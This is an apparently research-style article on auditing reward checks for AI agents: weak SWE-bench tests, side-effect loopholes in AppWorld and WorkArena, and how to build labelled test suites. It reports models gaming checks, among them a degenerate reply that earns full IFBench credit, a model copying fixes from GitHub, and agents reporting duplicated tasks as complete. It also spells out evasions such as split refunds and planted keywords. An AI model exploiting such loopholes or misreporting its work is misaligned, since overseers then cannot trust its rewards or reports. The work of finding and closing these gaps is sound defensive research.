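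Some responses sacrifice far more quality than an awkward constraint requires, though some loss is reasonable and a response can't be both very short and complete. When Yoon and colleagues added a constraint to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a request that it had answered well without the constraint. That reply earns full credit on IFBench. The example shows that the loophole is open to strong models as well as small ones, but not what caused the behaviour, since it comes from a finished model.

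Two remedies restored quality but lost much of the gain in meeting constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* added a reward model's score for the whole response, which brought AlpacaEval back to 31.6 but left IFBench at 30. Yoon and colleagues instead gave a bonus to responses that the original model would have been about as likely to produce without the constraint. They also gave no reward to responses more likely than the model's natural answer, because rewarding likelihood alone had encouraged repetition. Quality ended at 4.6, but the models met the constraints on only 35% of prompts. Part of the 45% under ordinary training must therefore have come from responses like the flower-shop answer.

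### Running code

A check that runs a program must specify what counts as the program's result. One of Ray's buggy checks accepts printed text. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns a word backwards, and the test word is "hello". A function that prints "olleh" and returns nothing passes this check, but any other code that calls the function gets no answer. The check should compare the function's return value with the expected value.

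A code check also needs a rule for programs that never finish. Without a time limit, the check hangs until something else stops it, and the reward then depends on how the interrupted run is recorded. If the trainer rewards "no failed tests" and the interrupted run has no recorded failures, an endless loop gets the full reward. The check should count the loop as a failure, not as an unknown result, because the model wrote it.

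Errors can also occur after the tests have run, when a script reads the log to determine which passed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes an audit of the SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks in which fixing only the log-reading script changed the verdicts on 79 patches in one benchmark and 64 in another.

### Test suites for real software

SWE-bench tasks come from bug reports on GitHub. The model receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch, and the check runs tests taken from the developers' fix. Several training sets follow the same design, so faults in such tests become faults in the reward. Developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix and did not need them to distinguish every correct patch from every wrong one.

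In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches to see whether the tests would accept them. The patches were for 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that engineers had already screened. The tests accepted at least one wrong patch in 14 of the 49 tasks (just under 29%). They did so on the first attempt in nine tasks, and in five more after Claude had seen which earlier patches the tests caught. On R2E-Gym, a training set, the tests accepted a wrong patch in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result, with only one attempt per task.

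These samples are small, and the first covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects. Running the tests confirms that a patch passes, but the evidence that it is wrong comes largely from the instructions Claude received, so a few patches could be harmless. However, a more persistent attacker would probably break more tasks.

Rajan also checked whether models do better on the tasks with weak tests. Across 134 published submissions, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for human engineers' ratings of difficulty. His margin of error, about ±2.3 points, is narrow because there were many submissions, but all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks are easier in some way the engineers missed, the comparison is biased in the same direction for every submission.

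In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) covered all 500 tasks. They wrote stronger tests for about half of them and re-ran patches from the 30 best agents. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

New tests can be wrong too. Rajan had a language model write tests to block his wrong patches, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the developers' correct fix. A second language model, which read the tests without running them, had approved many of these faulty tests. Even people may be unable to tell whether a patch is wrong. The same review describes PatchDiff, a study that generated inputs on which a model's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. Its researchers examined 77 suspicious patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong, 4 were correct and 51 were unclear, often because the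 bug report didn't specify the correct behavior.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function named get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task didn't specify. For example, one task's report describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

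OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. This is consistent with Rajan's result, because studying failures mostly reveals tests that are too strict, while writing wrong patches reveals tests that are too weak. A single suite can have both faults, for example by requiring the name get_annotation but barely testing what the function does.

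OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Strict tests and missing requirements were again among the main problems. The audit also looked for tests that pass incomplete work. Human engineers identified such tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in an AI-assisted review, so automated reviewers may be especially likely to overlook weak tests.

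The most direct evidence about training comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 tasks in the training set SWE-Gym. Two AI models wrote alternative fixes and ran them. In 1,091 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected a fix that at least one model judged valid, and both models agreed on 963 of those tasks. Running the tests confirmed the rejections, but only the models judged whether the fixes were valid.

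Tests that are so strict that only one implementation passes also reward the wrong skill, because the easiest way to pass is to know the original. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task never called for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. Agents with internet access can look up the fix instead. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, describes a model that copied the developers' fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The new version cuts off the network while the agent works and removes the project history that contains the fix.

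## Loopholes in checks on what an agent did to stored data

When an agent sends payments or edits records, the results are stored in a database, so the check has to inspect that data. People who write such checks tend to start from the request. They can easily turn "Ask each coworker for their share of the dinner" into assertions such as "Ana has received a request for $20" and "Ben has received a request for $35." But the request doesn't list everything the agent should leave alone, because that list would be endless. A check that follows the request closely tests the postcondition (the requested changes were made) but not the frame condition (nothing else changed), so it can miss a deleted contact or a second request to Ana.

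In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Richard Abrich looked for this gap in two agent benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player, which the agent operates through their programming interfaces. In WorkArena, the agent uses a web browser to do office tasks on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to record things like IT incidents and equipment. Researchers also train models on tasks from both benchmarks. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, so he has an interest in finding such gaps, but he has published his code and evidence.

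### Editing a correct run

Software engineers judge a test suite by mutation testing, in which they plant small faults in a program and see how many the tests catch. Abrich applied the same idea to verifiers, altering a correct run instead of a program. He took the benchmark's reference solution and made one edit by hand, such as repeating the last write (an action that creates, changes or removes stored data). His software then executed the edited run from a clean start, using only actions open to any agent. A separate program, the end-state check, read the stored data before the software called the benchmark's own verifier.

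Abrich counted a false acceptance only if the verifier passed the run and the end-state check had confirmed the intended damage. The confirmation matters because some edits do no harm. For example, following the same artist twice may leave the same data as following them once, and the verifier would then be right to pass the run. A raw count of undetected edits, such as the 5,929 in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, is therefore only an upper limit on the number of faults the checks missed.

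The method has six requirements:

1. Every run can start from the same clean state.
2. There is a reference solution that the verifier accepts.
3. A program can edit and replay the actions.
4. The verifier is deterministic, and the auditor can call it unmodified and patch a copy of it.
5. Evidence independent of the verifier can confirm the particular wrong effect.
6. The verifier's expectations stay fixed throughout the run.

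WorkArena meets them only in part. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that it runs on live remote servers and has no deterministic reset or snapshots. Keeping the verifier's expectations fixed was also hard. In an earlier version of the audit, the form-filling code shared a settings object with the verifier and, on hardware tasks, overwrote the expected serial number with its own. Abrich had counted nine of these runs as confirmed false acceptances, but with its original expectations the verifier would have rejected them for a wrong serial number. No automated step flagged the fault, and he found it later by reading the code. His repaired software gives the form-filling code and the verifier separate copies of the object, and compares fingerprints of the verifier's expectations at four points in the run.

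### The fourth payment request

One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three. Abrich repeated the last request, which created a fourth request and an extra notification. Both runs passed all four of the task's tests.

The tests guard against some side effects by checking which database tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests. But the task calls for new rows in the payment-request table, and no test counts them, so a fourth row goes undetected.

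To check the new requests, the tests build a dictionary, a data structure that stores one value for each key. The key is the person who receives the request and the value is the amount. Suppose the agent asks Ana for $20, Ben for $35, Carl for $28 and then Carl for $28 again. The dictionary has only one place for Carl, so it ends up with the same three entries as in the correct run. (In an ordinary Python dictionary a later value replaces an earlier one, so a run that first asked Carl for $280 and then for $28 might pass too. Abrich didn't test that.)

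Another AppWorld task, in which the agent adds songs to a music queue, has the same weakness. Its tests compare sets of songs, and a set contains each item only once, so they don't detect a song that was added twice. Reviewers can look for this weakness by searching a check's code for places where it converts a list of records to a set or dictionary before comparing, which removes duplicates.

### What the AppWorld tests caught

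Abrich audited 48 AppWorld tasks, made up of three variants of each of 16 templates. He couldn't apply every edit to every task.

| Edit to the correct run | Runs graded | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim success but write nothing | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Leave out the last write | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Keep only the first of several similar writes | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Change one written value | 33 | 33 | 0 |
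| Repeat the last write | 48 | 9 | 39 |

The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work but passed 39 of the 48 with a repeated write. In 33 of those 39, the repeat did not increase AppWorld's count of database writes. These passes are probably harmless, but Abrich left them unconfirmed because his end-state check counted writes and did not compare values. The other six, the three variants of the dinner task and the three of the song-queue task, are confirmed false acceptances.

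Counting templates is more informative than counting runs, because variants of one template almost always get the same verdict. The repeat added writes in five of the 16 templates. The tests caught it in three and missed it in two. The sample is small and Abrich did not draw it at random, so it can't be used to estimate how often AppWorld's tests miss side effects in general. It covers 8 of the 30 templates in AppWorld's training set, and repeating the last write was the only side effect he tried there.

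The contrast between the first four rows and the last also needs some caution. Abrich wrote his edits after reading the verifiers' code, so he knew where side effects might get through. Other verifiers are much worse at catching missing work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, by removing one step from a correct run or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. The official verifier accepted at least one of these wrong runs on 33 tasks, and on average it caught only 53% of the wrong runs for those tasks.

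Some independent evidence suggests that checks commonly miss side effects. Abrich cites a preprint, posted while his own work was under way, in which Sun edited saved end states from three benchmarks. The official checks rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits, and all ten they missed were changes to unrelated data in the ToolSandbox benchmark.

### A warning flag that disappears

WorkArena's form tasks ask an agent to create a record, such as an incident report, with certain values in certain fields. The verifier compares those fields in the saved record with the requested values. It doesn't compare the other fields, and relies instead on a script in the web page that sets a warning flag when the agent changes one of them. If the verifier finds the flag, it gives no reward.

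The flag exists only in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page. To test whether the flag survives, Abrich paired each correct run with an edited run that also filled in one extra field, and called the verifier once after submission. Both runs were valid in 36 pairs. The verifier passed all 36 edited runs, although the saved records contained the unrequested values.

The other 48 of the 84 pairs he scheduled remain unresolved. In 27 of them, WorkArena generated new serial numbers, so the two runs were no longer comparable. In the other 21, the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled. The valid pairs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms, so the result shows that the loophole exists but not how many of WorkArena's fields it affects.

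Calling the verifier once at the end is not the only way to use it. BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, calls it after every step the agent takes. If the agent fills in the extra field and submits the form in a single step, the verifier still sees only the new page. If each action is a separate step, the verifier has a chance to read the flag while the form is open. Abrich tested the 12 fields this way, with a check after every field entry:

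| Extra field | When the agent filled it | Runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | None |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | None |
| Text box or link to another record | Last | 8 | Full |
| No extra field (correct run) | – | 12 | Full |

Abrich attributes this to browsers reporting changes at different times. The browser reports a change to a drop-down list as soon as the user picks an option, but reports a change to a text box only when the user moves to something else on the page. If the agent fills in the text box first, moving to the next field sets the flag, and the next check finds it. If the agent fills in the text box last, it then clicks the submit button. The flag may be set then, but the page is replaced before the verifier can check it.

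Readings taken just before submission fit this account, because the flag was set in all four drop-down runs and in none of the eight others. But in two runs that changed an incident's category, the flag stayed set after submission, and the verifier rejected both runs. Abrich has no explanation for those. He used one set of starting values per field and tried only the first and last positions.

### Counting records and comparing whole states

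Abrich repaired the AppWorld tests by adding one assertion to each template. The dinner task now requires exactly one new payment request for each coworker who still owes money, and the music task requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The patched tests rejected all six duplicate runs and passed all six correct ones. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends count checks like these.

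A repair could also reject good runs that differ from the reference solution. Abrich had 17 older runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on four of the six tasks. The patched tests passed the same 13 runs as the original tests. In one of those 13, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests detected. A count assertion closes one loophole but doesn't check for other side effects.

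For WorkArena, he saved the flag in the browser's storage, which persists across page loads. The patched verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. Comparing every other field in the saved record with its default value might also work and wouldn't depend on the page, but he hasn't tested it.

A more general repair is to compare the whole database with its expected final state. In the example task in *τ-bench* (2024), a run succeeds only if its one database write is the expected item return and its messages contain the right amounts. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the general approach, in which a reference series of tool calls produces a target state and any run that ends in an equivalent state is accepted.

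*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses the snapshot comparison described earlier, which doesn't need a complete target state. Each assertion describes an expected change and how many rows should match it. The whole task scores zero if there is any change that no assertion or list of ignored fields covers. A run that satisfies eight of ten assertions but deletes something unexpected therefore scores 0 instead of 8. The fourth payment request would fail because four rows would match where the assertions allow three.

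Whole-state comparison against a single target may wrongly reject valid results, because many tasks have more than one acceptable outcome. For one study in *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) included a second valid outcome for 42 of the 48 tasks. Whole-state comparison can also pass empty runs. In 24 of the τ²-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the reference solution makes no change to the database, and an empty run got full marks on 23 of them.

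A check that a value stayed the same should compare it with the run's own starting data. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, the agent must assign a garden plot to someone without changing the plot's status. A language model wrote a check for this task using data in which the status was "Active", and it hard-coded that value. When the researchers changed the starting status to "Dormant", the check rejected a run that correctly left the status alone and accepted one that switched it to "Active". A second check, which compared the status before and after the run, gave the correct result in every case.

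Frame conditions can also be written for tools instead of tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a written contract for each tool, with clauses requiring everything outside the tool's advertised effect to stay unchanged. Checking these clauses can reveal a refund tool that also closes the customer's account. It would not reveal the duplicate payment request, because both calls do what the contract specifies and only the task determines how many calls are correct.

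### When a duplicate is the agent's fault

Agents sometimes repeat writes even when no one plants the error. Abrich examined AppWorld's published 2024 baseline runs and found 249 that created a payment request. In 29 of these the agent made the same call twice, and in 6 the database ended up with two identical new requests. All 29 runs failed, 9 of them on a test that required exactly one new request, so none of the repeats led to an undeserved pass. However, the agents were old and the tasks did not include the two affected templates.

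Retries are one source of duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built simulated services whose writes sometimes time out or return errors, and told agents to do everything exactly once. Frontier models duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes when the agent could immediately look up whether it had worked, 56% when the first request was still on its way, and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

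Checking the records before retrying can't prevent every duplicate. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no sign of it in the records. The agent can't tell whether the request was lost or is delayed and will arrive later. Retrying creates a duplicate if the request was only delayed, but an agent that never retries will fail whenever a request is lost. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking the records can avoid both failures without a known limit on the delay.

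The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out the request for each key at most once. When Li made keys available for every write, agents used them in 98% of episodes and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. A count assertion is a fair reward only if the agent can avoid duplicates, so an environment with unreliable writes should offer keys before anyone adds the assertion.

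Li also counts duplicates that the agent later undid, since a customer refunded for a double charge was still charged twice. A comparison of final states can miss such a duplicate if the agent removes the extra record before the run ends. Li's check avoids this by reading a ledger of every effect.

### Why a search for higher scores misses it

Many audits look for ways to get a high score without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an automated auditor that does this, and according to Abrich it reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. This kind of search misses the duplicate payment run, because the agent has done the task and its score is the same as the correct run's. An auditor that compares rewards with and without the exploit will measure no difference.

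Abrich identified three training methods whose task set includes the dinner task. All three calculate the reward from the test results, so they would give the duplicate run the same full reward as the correct one. Training on that task would therefore not correct a model that already sends duplicates, though it would not teach a model to send them either.

Where writes sometimes fail, training could indirectly favour retrying without checking whether the first attempt worked, because a retry helps if that attempt failed and isn't penalised if it succeeded. Nobody has shown this for either loophole. Abrich trained no model, but he proposes training one on the original tests and another on the repaired tests, then counting the duplicates each produces.

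Someone has to look at the stored data to find such loopholes. Asking a language model to review the passing runs is a poor substitute so far. In AgentHorizon, a test of such judges that Abrich cites, GPT-5.5 was the best at spotting harmful side effects, but it correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs.

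## Writing the should-trigger and should-not-trigger suite

An engineer can find many loopholes before training by running the check on a suite of agent runs that people have already labeled with the correct verdicts. In a should-trigger case, the agent breaks the rule, so the check must report a violation. In a should-not-trigger case, the agent follows the rule or the rule doesn't apply, so the check must not report a violation. When the verdict determines the reward, a missed violation is a false acceptance, and a wrongly reported one is a false rejection.

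### Precedents from linters

Programmers already test other kinds of rules this way. ESLint is a linter, a program that searches JavaScript code for likely mistakes. Its tester runs each rule on two lists of code snippets, "valid" and "invalid". The rule must report errors on the invalid snippets and none on the valid ones. The ESLint project accepts a new core rule only if its author includes unit tests.

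Semgrep, a similar tool for many programming languages, uses comments in the test code as labels. The comment "ruleid" means the rule must flag the next line, and "ok" means it must not. Semgrep's documentation page *Test rules* uses a rule about eval, a Python function that runs text as code, as an example. The rule flags eval when the program passes it a variable, which might hold text typed by a user, and ignores it when the text is fixed in the program.

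Two more lines in the example record known faults in the rule. The first calls eval on user input under a new name, totally_safe_eval. The rule misses this call, so its label is "todoruleid". The second calls eval on the output of a function that is supposed to return only safe text. The rule flags this call needlessly, so its label is "todook". Semgrep's tester doesn't count either line as a failure, so an author can record a fault before knowing how to fix it.

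Trail of Bits, a security company, forbids both "todo" labels in its workflow for writing Semgrep rules and requires every test to pass. This is the safer policy for a check used as a reward. If a linter misses a renamed function, a person may still catch the bug, but a model in training can earn reward from the same gap thousands of times. A known gap is still worth recording, provided the record blocks training on the check until someone closes the gap.

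Tests can have bugs too. ESLint's tester used to ignore misspelt fields in a test's expected errors, so a test that spelt "message" as "messsage" never checked the message. When a contributor made the tester reject unknown fields, the change exposed 90 tests with such typos. typescript-eslint, which adapts the tester for TypeScript, requires every invalid case to specify the expected errors.

A reward's test suite should store a reason with each expected violation, such as "the agent refunded $150 but the customer had accepted only $120". A check that fires on every large refund would correctly flag that run, but for the wrong reason.

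### Labelling runs before running the check

Suppose an author finishes a check for the refund rule, writes a test run with two $75 refunds on one order, and sees that the check doesn't trigger. Neither refund is above $100, so the author labels the run "should not trigger". But the rule limits the total on an order, and this customer received $150 without confirming anything. The test now treats the bug as correct behavior, so anyone who fixes the check will make the test fail.

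To avoid this, the author should label every run from the written rule before running the check on it. Writing the suite before the code makes this easier, and Trail of Bits requires that order. The author can still use the code to decide which runs to write, but not to decide the right verdict. Abrich, for example, read the AppWorld verifiers before deciding how to alter correct runs.

Labels should use the four verdicts from the written rule (satisfied, violated, not applicable and unknown). "Should not trigger" covers both a refund the customer confirmed and a conversation with no refund, and a check can get one right and the other wrong.

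Each case needs every record that a check might read, including the chat, the tool calls, the payment ledger and the customer's form replies. It is safer to play out the run in the real environment and save these records than to write them by hand, because handwritten records may differ from what the environment produces. For example, a payment system might keep a ledger row marked "failed" for every refund it refuses. A check tested only on handwritten ledgers that lack such rows could mistakenly include them in the refund total.

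### Choosing the runs

The first two runs should be an obvious violation and an obvious case of compliance. For the refund rule, these could be a $150 refund issued without asking the customer and a $150 refund issued after the customer accepted a form showing $150. A check that gets either one wrong usually has a simple bug, such as reading the wrong field.

Next, the author writes pairs of runs that differ in one fact. Changing the amount on the compliant run's form from $150 to $120 makes the run a violation. A check that gives both runs the same verdict isn't using the amount. The author can make other pairs from the same run by having the customer decline the form, attaching the form to a different order, or moving the acceptance to after the refund. Each new run should contain only one change, because a check can reject a run with three faults while missing two of them.

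Pairs can also test changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as translating the chat into another language or adding a polite greeting.

Any number in the rule needs test cases on both sides of it. The refund rule needs one run with a total of $100.00 and another with $100.01. When a task in the agent benchmark *Gaia2* requires an action three minutes after an event, the verifier accepts the action from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late, so a suite for this rule would include actions at 174, 175, 205 and 206 seconds. The verifier checks timing only when the required delay is longer than one second, so the suite would also need cases on both sides of that threshold.

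Evasions are runs that break the rule but contain something a check might count as compliance. A test writer can invent them by listing the evidence a check could read and asking how an agent could produce it without following the rule. If the check searches the chat for certain words, the agent could write them itself. If the check measures the size of each refund, the agent could split a large refund into small ones.

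Unusual but valid runs test for false rejections. An agent might get the customer's consent in Spanish, retry after an error, or do the steps in an unexpected order. Labelling these runs often forces a decision that the rule's author had put off. Gaia2's verifier, for example, lets an agent look up any amount of information and make independent changes in any order. But it fails an agent that sends a message through the Messages app when the reference solution uses the Chats app, or one that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. Gaia2 rejects the corrected run to distinguish it from one that got the event right the first time, though another team might reasonably accept both.

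Finally, the suite needs runs where the rule doesn't apply, such as a small refund or a conversation about delivery times. These catch checks that fire by default, perhaps because the code treats a missing form as a violation even when nobody received a refund. A few runs with damaged evidence, such as an unreadable ledger, test whether the check returns "unknown".

### Twelve runs for the refund rule

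Suppose a programmer writes a quick check for the refund rule that reports a violation when a single refund exceeds $100 and the word "confirm" has not appeared earlier in the chat. The table shows how this keyword check does on twelve runs. As in the written rule, only an accepted form counts as confirmation.

| | What happens in the run | Correct verdict | Keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent refunds $150 without asking | Violated | Fires (right) |
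| 2 | The agent writes "customer confirms" and refunds $150, though the customer never replied | Violated | Silent (wrong) |
| 3 | The customer declines a form for $150 and writes "I do not confirm", but the agent refunds it anyway | Violated | Silent (wrong) |
| 4 | The customer writes "I confirm, please refund me" before anyone names an amount, and the agent refunds $150 | Violated | Silent (wrong) |
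| 5 | The customer accepts a form for $120 and writes "I confirm", and the agent refunds $150 | Violated | Silent (wrong) |
| 6 | The agent makes two $75 refunds on one order without asking | Violated | Silent (wrong) |
| 7 | The agent refunds $80 without asking | Not applicable | Silent (right) |
| 8 | The customer accepts a form for $150 and writes "yes, go ahead", and the agent refunds $150 | Satisfied | Fires (wrong) |
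| 9 | The same exchange takes place in Spanish ("sí, adelante") | Satisfied | Fires (wrong) |
| 10 | The customer accepts a form for $120 and writes "I confirm"; the first refund attempt fails and the second succeeds | Satisfied | Silent (right) |
| 11 | The agent refunds exactly $100 without asking | Not applicable | Silent (right) |
| 12 | The agent answers a question and refunds nothing | Not applicable | Silent (right) |

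The keyword check gets one of the six should-trigger runs and four of the six should-not-trigger runs right, for a total of five out of twelve. A check that never fired would get six. A combined score can therefore be misleading, so the author should report the two groups separately.

Even four out of six flatters the check. Three of those four runs are ones where the rule doesn't apply. In the three runs where the customer properly agreed to a large refund, it gets only one right, and that is because the customer happened to use the expected word. (If the Spanish-speaking customer had written "confirmo", the check would have stayed silent there too, since that word contains "confirm".)

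Used as a reward, this check would favour agents that split their refunds or write "confirm" somewhere in every chat. It would also penalise agents that got a clear "yes" to the right amount. Adding "yes" and "sí" to the list of accepted words would fix the results for two of the runs, but the check would then treat a customer's "yes" to a question about their address as approval of a refund.

A better check implements the written rule by comparing each order's running total in the payment ledger with the customer's latest form reply, instead of reading the chat. The next table shows its results for the same twelve runs.

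| Runs | Latest form reply | Refunds in the ledger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | None | $150 | Violated |
| 3 | Declined $150 | $150 | Violated |
| 5 | Accepted $120 | $150 | Violated |
| 6 | None | $75, then $75 | Violated |
| 7 | None | $80 | Not applicable |
| 8 and 9 | Accepted $150 | $150 | Satisfied |
| 10 | Accepted $120 | $120 | Satisfied |
| 11 | None | $100 | Not applicable |
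| 12 | None | None | Not applicable |

All twelve verdicts are correct, including the one on the retried refund, which appears in the ledger only once.

However, the suite tests this check less thoroughly than the score of twelve out of twelve suggests. The check never reads the chat, so it can't distinguish between runs where the agent refunds $150 without asking, writes "customer confirms", or acts on a confirmation that named no amount. Those evasions were designed for a check that searches for words, so the suite still needs evasions that target the records this check reads.

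A thirteenth run provides one. Suppose the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit and uses it to give the customer $150 in credit without asking. The shop keeps credit in a separate ledger, so the record check finds no refund and returns "not applicable".

Whether this breaks the rule is debatable. The original sentence covered "returning more than $100 in total on an order", which could include credit, but the detailed version covers only refunds in the payment ledger. If the shop decides that credit counts, the check falsely accepted the run, and the fault was in the written rule before anyone coded it. As with the renamed eval in Semgrep's example, the agent gets the same effect through a tool with another name. The run belongs in the suite as a failing case, and the author should check the agent's other tools for any that can return money or its equivalent.

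### Getting a second set of labels

Someone who writes both the rule and the labels will tend to read any ambiguity in the rule the way they meant it. A second person should therefore use the written rule to label the runs in mixed order, without seeing the first set of labels or the check's output.

When two people label a run differently, one of them may have made a mistake, which is easy to fix, or the rule may be ambiguous. For example, one person might mark the store-credit run as a violation because the customer got $150, while another might mark it "not applicable" because the payment ledger is empty. Choosing a label wouldn't make the rule any clearer, so the shop should first decide what the rule means and rewrite it.

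The second person should label without seeing the first person's labels, because it is easy to agree with an existing label. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both blind and non-blind review. In a small study of whether coding agents follow users' preferences, one author labelled 29 checks and a second audited the labels. For the system itself, the team automated a blind review.

TellOnce turns a user's corrections into rules that a coding agent should follow in later tasks. When a language model proposes a check for a rule, it also writes three to nine test cases. These must include compliant and violating cases for each stage where the check will run, and at least one case where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call then receives the rule, the check and the cases, but not the expected labels or the reasoning behind them. It labels every case and judges whether the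 check is faithful to the rule.

TellOnce rejects the proposal if there is even one disagreement over a label. If the labels agree, it runs the check on every case and activates it only if all the verdicts match. The first model can use the reason for a rejection to revise its proposal, for up to three rounds. If no version passes, the agent still sees the rule as guidance, but nothing checks whether it complies. If the rule is ambiguous, TellOnce doesn't use it at all.

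One of the paper's examples is the rule "in this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed". A file contains the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections."

| Verdict | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Reworded the comment as "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once." |
| Violated | Kept the retry but deleted the explanation |
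| Not applicable | Edited a file outside the project |
| Unknown | Edited the comment, but the record doesn't include the earlier version |

The reworded comment is an unusual but valid case. A check that compared the two comments as strings would reject it.

This activation test is a sensible minimum, but three cases can be too few. The keyword check for refunds could pass with three, because it correctly fires on a $150 refund that the agent never asked about, and doesn't fire when the customer accepts $150 and writes "I confirm" or when there is no refund. TellOnce wouldn't use simple code for that rule, because it restricts coded checks to a few basic tests on rules without conditions or exceptions, and gives more complicated rules to a language model. But anyone copying the procedure for a coded check should add evasions and boundary cases to the required list.

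A second model is also a weaker reviewer than a second person if it tends to misread rules in the same way as the first model. The published results don't isolate the effect of the blind review, because Zhou and colleagues compared complete systems. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna broke users' preferences in 49.8% of rounds when it received the relevant rules as text and in 34.7% with the full system, but the full system also told the agent about violations and let it revise its work.

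### Freezing part of the suite

If a check is repaired each time it fails a test, it will eventually pass every test its author can see, and those tests will no longer show how it handles new runs. Before coding starts, part of the suite should be set aside and kept hidden from whoever writes the check, so that it can still provide some evidence of this.

The hidden part should consist of whole kinds of run that the visible part lacks. If the visible part has an unconfirmed refund of $150 and the hidden part has one of $160, the check will almost certainly give both the same verdict, as it did with most variants of a single task in AppWorld. Hiding every run that involves a retry would better test whether the check's logic is right in general. Once the author has studied a failed hidden run to repair the check, that run belongs with the visible ones, and someone has to write a new hidden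 run.

*EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Spurthi, 2026) gives an example of repeated repair. Its system generates training examples of tool calls from an API's specification, which lists the operations a piece of software offers and the parameters each one needs. The system never runs the calls. A program checks each one against the specification to confirm that the operation exists, the method is right, and the required parameters are present with the right types.

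The team tested this check on 45 valid examples and on deliberately broken versions of them. It passed all the valid examples, but at first it caught only 57% to 80% of the broken ones. This was partly because the code that read the specifications skipped any parameter defined by reference to a shared list. For GitHub's API, it found 67 required parameters instead of 1,721. The check could therefore pass an example that lacked a required parameter, and tests on valid examples couldn't have revealed this.

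After several repairs, the check caught 43 of 44 broken examples, or 98%:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong method | 12 of 12 |
| Missing required parameter | 11 of 11 |
| Operation that doesn't exist | 12 of 12 |
| Parameter of the wrong type | 8 of 9 |

The team had repaired the check using the same four kinds of fault, so the 98% shows that the repairs worked but doesn't predict how the check would do on a fifth kind. Thimmaraju and colleagues say that a well-typed but absurd value, such as a negative charge, would still pass. A hidden set with other kinds of fault would have given a better estimate. The study was also a small pilot.

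Some of the repairs changed the program used to corrupt the examples, so some of the early misses may have been faults in the tests rather than in the check. An author who corrupts runs automatically should confirm that each corrupted run breaks the rule, as Abrich did by reading the stored data.

### Adding runs from real agents

Runs that people invent or alter may not resemble what agents do, so Gaia2's developers tested its verifier in two stages. *ARE* (2025), a Meta Superintelligence Labs paper on the software that runs Gaia2, also describes this testing.

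The verifier compares everything the agent changed with a reference list of changes. It first counts how often the agent used each tool that writes data and fails the run if the counts differ from the reference, so a fourth payment request would fail the run. It then tries to match each reference action with one of the agent's. Code compares exact values, such as the ID of the email the agent is replying to, while a language model judges whether flexible text, such as the body of the reply, means the same as the reference. The verifier also checks the order and timing of the actions.

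In the first stage, the team altered reference solutions in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong, and confirmed that the verdicts matched. With this verifier, a test author could swap two independent actions, which should still pass, or move an action ahead of one it depends on, which should fail. These tests are quick to run after every code change. But *ARE* warns that they "only catch anticipated behaviors", and that an altered solution may look unlike anything a real agent would produce.

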